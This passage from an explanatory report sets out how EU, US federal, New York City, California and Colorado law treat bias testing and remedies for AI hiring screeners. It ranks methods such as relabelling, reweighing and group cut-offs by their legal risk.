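- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, with strong security and privacy protection.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
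- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The extension creates no duty to look for bias, so a deployer can still choose not to find out its applicants' ethnicity.

Two of the conditions, the ban on sharing and the duty to delete, affect the choice of remedy. If an employer holds data on applicants' ethnicity and a vendor holds the model, the ban makes it hard to use the data and the model together, although the vendor could send the employer a program that runs the test. Relabelling and retraining are compatible with the duty to delete because they need group data for a limited time. Group cut-offs are harder to reconcile with that duty, since an employer would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the cut-offs.

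EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, counts the wider permission to process special categories of personal data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. An article on Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities also commented on this processing in January 2026, when the Omnibus was still a proposal. They accepted the aim of making the Act easier to apply but warned against lowering the protection of personal data. The final text keeps the test of strict necessity.

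### What else the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus delayed the duties to examine data and act on biases but did not alter them. They were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend obligations that already applied. The permission in Article 4a applies now, so that providers can prepare. In December 2026, a company may therefore use ethnicity data to test its screener if it meets the six conditions, but Article 10 does not yet require the test. Equality law still prohibits discrimination.

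Many older systems may never come under Article 10. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act applies only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The design-change condition could discourage repairs, because retraining a screener on corrected labels would bring it under the Act if the retraining counted as a significant design change.

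The European Union has also told the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission can then limit duties for AI in those products, including those in Article 10.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 10, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes employers liable for two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice has a significant adverse effect on a protected group. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) compares these with direct and indirect discrimination, the nearest terms in the EU and UK, but European courts have rarely given statistics much weight and prefer to look at the circumstances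 of the case.

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three stages. Suppose the hiring company uses a screener trained on Record 1, and B is a racial group:

1. An applicant shows that the screener causes a disparity. It accepts 50% of A and 25% of B, a ratio of 0.5, well below the 0.8 in the four-fifths guideline.
2. The company must show that the screener is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might point out that the screener predicts managers' ratings perfectly.
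3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the company's needs with less disparity, if the company refuses to adopt it.

A screener trained on corrected labels would be a strong candidate for the less discriminatory alternative, because it closes the gap and finds all of B's qualified applicants. The applicant's best legal argument here relies on the remedy that fits the source of the bias.

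Rejected applicants have to find the less discriminatory alternative themselves, but they seldom have the model, its training data or the means to retrain it. Title VII doesn't expressly require employers to search for one. Emily Black and four co-authors argued in 2024 that companies should have to make a reasonable search. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but differ in their effects on groups, so a company that stops at the first accurate one may be imposing a disparity it could easily avoid. The argument is strongest when the labels are sound, because a search through models that all predict the managers' flawed ratings may never reach the best alternative.

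### The ban on adjusting test scores

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked job seekers on an aptitude test by comparing each person only with others of the same racial group. Congress banned this practice, known as race norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In selecting people for jobs or promotions, an employer may not do any of the following because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin:

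- "adjust the scores" of an employment-related test, which describes standardising or recalibrating scores by group
- "use different cutoff scores", which describes separate cut-offs for each group
- "otherwise alter the results", which is broad enough for reject option classification and for the random acceptances and rejections that equalize error rates.

The ban therefore covers most post-processing in hiring, including the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. Its text has no exception for a test that understates one group's ability. If every score in B is five points too low, an employer can't add the five points back for B alone. It can replace the faulty questions, retrain the model or lower the cut-off for everyone. But a lower cut-off would also let more of A's applicants pass, both qualified and unqualified, so the gap would not close in the same way.

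The limits of the ban are less clear. The Act does not define an employment-related test. Online games that produce a score closely resemble one, but whether a model that ranks CVs counts is more debatable. Courts have also given employers some room to account for physical differences. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the FBI could set different push-up minimums for men and women if the minimums placed an equal burden on both. That reasoning is hard to apply to a score for job skills. The ban doesn't apply outside employment, so a hospital that recalibrates a risk score by group has to consider other laws.

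### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact.

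Applicants can still sue for disparate impact because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But they now have to sue without the help of federal investigators, who could once demand an employer's data. That loss matters a great deal when the evidence is inside a model, though state law can partly make up for it.

The change also lowers the risk of federal enforcement for employers that do nothing about a gap. Employers that close the gap by treating groups differently face at least as much risk as before, because disparate treatment remains a federal enforcement priority.

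### City and state laws

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but no remedy. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, summarises the rules. An employer may not use such a tool unless an audit has taken place within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The final rule, which DCWP (2023) adopted, bases the audit on an impact ratio:

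$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

An independent auditor calculates it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. If the results suggest a disparate impact, the law does not require the employer to stop using the tool or take any other specific action, according to DCWP. DCWP also says it refers discrimination claims to another city agency, the Commission on Human Rights.

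The ratio doesn't account for who was qualified, so auditors can't use it to identify the source of a bias or to tell whether a remedy worked. It is 0.5 for both of the hiring company's records. On Record 1, accepting more of B's applicants at random would raise it to 1.0, and so would correcting the labels. The audit can also miss a gap at one employer, because the city's rule allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling hid bias against Black applicants in the 2026 study of pymetrics.

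California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to these decisions and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require testing, but when someone brings a claim, the quality and scope of an employer's anti-bias testing can count as evidence, as can the results and the employer's response to them. An employer that finds a gap and ignores it could therefore be worse off than under New York's law, where publishing the ratio completes the audit requirement.

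Colorado had planned to go furthest, with a 2024 AI Act that would have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

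The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Vendors must describe their AI systems' training data and known limits. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a system and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part it played. Rejected applicants can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law.

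The right to correction does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but probably not the error in Record 1, a manager's judgment that the applicant was unqualified. The human review provision is better designed. The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision and not default to the system's output. Those conditions address automation bias, but only for people who ask for a review.

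The Colorado General Assembly left existing discrimination law in place, and complying with the new statute is no defence to a discrimination claim. Courts will divide fault between vendor and employer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Vendors therefore still have a financial reason to reduce bias, even though the statute does not require them to test for it.

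### Which remedies carry the most legal risk

Waller and colleagues show how closing a gap in selection rates can itself be discrimination. In their example, ten men and ten women apply for six interviews, and a model selects four men and two women. After mitigation, it selects three of each. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's rises from 50% to 100%, but one woman has gained an interview because she is a woman, and one man has lost his. They call this positive discrimination and argue that every method with access to people's protected attributes carries some risk of it, especially post-processing, because it often changes individual decisions according to group.

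The cause of the gap matters here too. Suppose managers had underrated women in the training data, and a model retrained on accurate labels selected three men and three women. The numbers would be the same, but nobody would have gained or lost a place because of a rule that used their sex. The ranking below extends this reasoning to the main remedies in US hiring.

| Remedy | When it uses a person's group | Legal risk |
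|---|---|---|
| Tracing missing applicants, relabelling, predicting a better outcome | While checking past data, if at all | Lowest |
| Reweighing, worst-group training, fairness constraints, adversarial debiasing | During training | Unsettled |
| Separate models for each group, disparate impact remover | At each decision | High |
| Group cut-offs, recalibration by group, reject option classification | At each decision | Highest, because the 1991 ban describes them |

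A company is in a safer legal position if it corrects its labels before it screens anyone than if it discards a ranking after seeing who came top. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed. To discard them lawfully, the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

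Waller and colleagues consider US law less strict than UK law because it sometimes allows quotas or relaxed selection criteria. The 1991 ban removes much of that freedom for employment tests. UK law prohibits changing an outcome because of a protected attribute, except in special cases of "positive action". For example, an employer may sometimes use an underrepresented characteristic to choose between equally qualified candidates. The EU's Court of Justice has similarly accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates if employers still consider each case individually, but it rejected a rule that preferred less qualified candidates. Reject option classification resembles such a tie-break, but two people with scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are not necessarily equally qualified.

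### The dispute over training

With fairness constraints or adversarial debiasing, a company can use group data to train a model and then withhold that data when the model assesses new applicants. Courts have not settled whether training a model this way is disparate treatment.

The main argument that removing bias during training is lawful is that every applicant faces the same rule, so two people with identical CVs get identical scores, whatever their race. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race, and training a model resembles designing a test. The legal scholar Pauline Kim adds that applicants have no right to a place that a biased model would have given them, so removing the bias takes nothing from them that the law protects. If Kim is right, some of what Waller and colleagues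 call positive discrimination only corrects an error.

The opposing argument is that the company chose this rule over another because of its effect on racial groups, and that a rule can be neutral on its face and still have a discriminatory purpose. A court might also read the ban on "otherwise" altering results to include a model whose training penalised it for accepting too few people from one group.

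A model that follows a neutral rule can still favor one group by using proxies. In 2018, the computer scientists Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley trained a hiring model to equalize outcomes between men and women without taking an applicant's sex as an input. Their simulated data included work experience, which was relevant to the job, and hair length, which was not. The model began to favor long hair because more women had it. This helped some long-haired men, but some short-haired women lost their places. The researchers argued that using sex openly would have closed the gap with less harm to accuracy and to people within each group, but that approach is the most likely to break the law in hiring.

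The strength of each argument depends on what the training corrects. On Record 2, weighting B's recorded qualified applicants by three restores the proportions in the company's real applicant pool. The company can defend those weights as a more accurate description of who applied, and would use the same method if the missing applicants were from A. A constraint that forces equal acceptance rates is harder to defend on those grounds without evidence of missing people or wrong labels, because its only stated purpose is the balance between groups. Keeping the evidence behind a diagnosis, such as the list of missing applications or the results of a blind relabelling, could therefore matter in court as well as in training.
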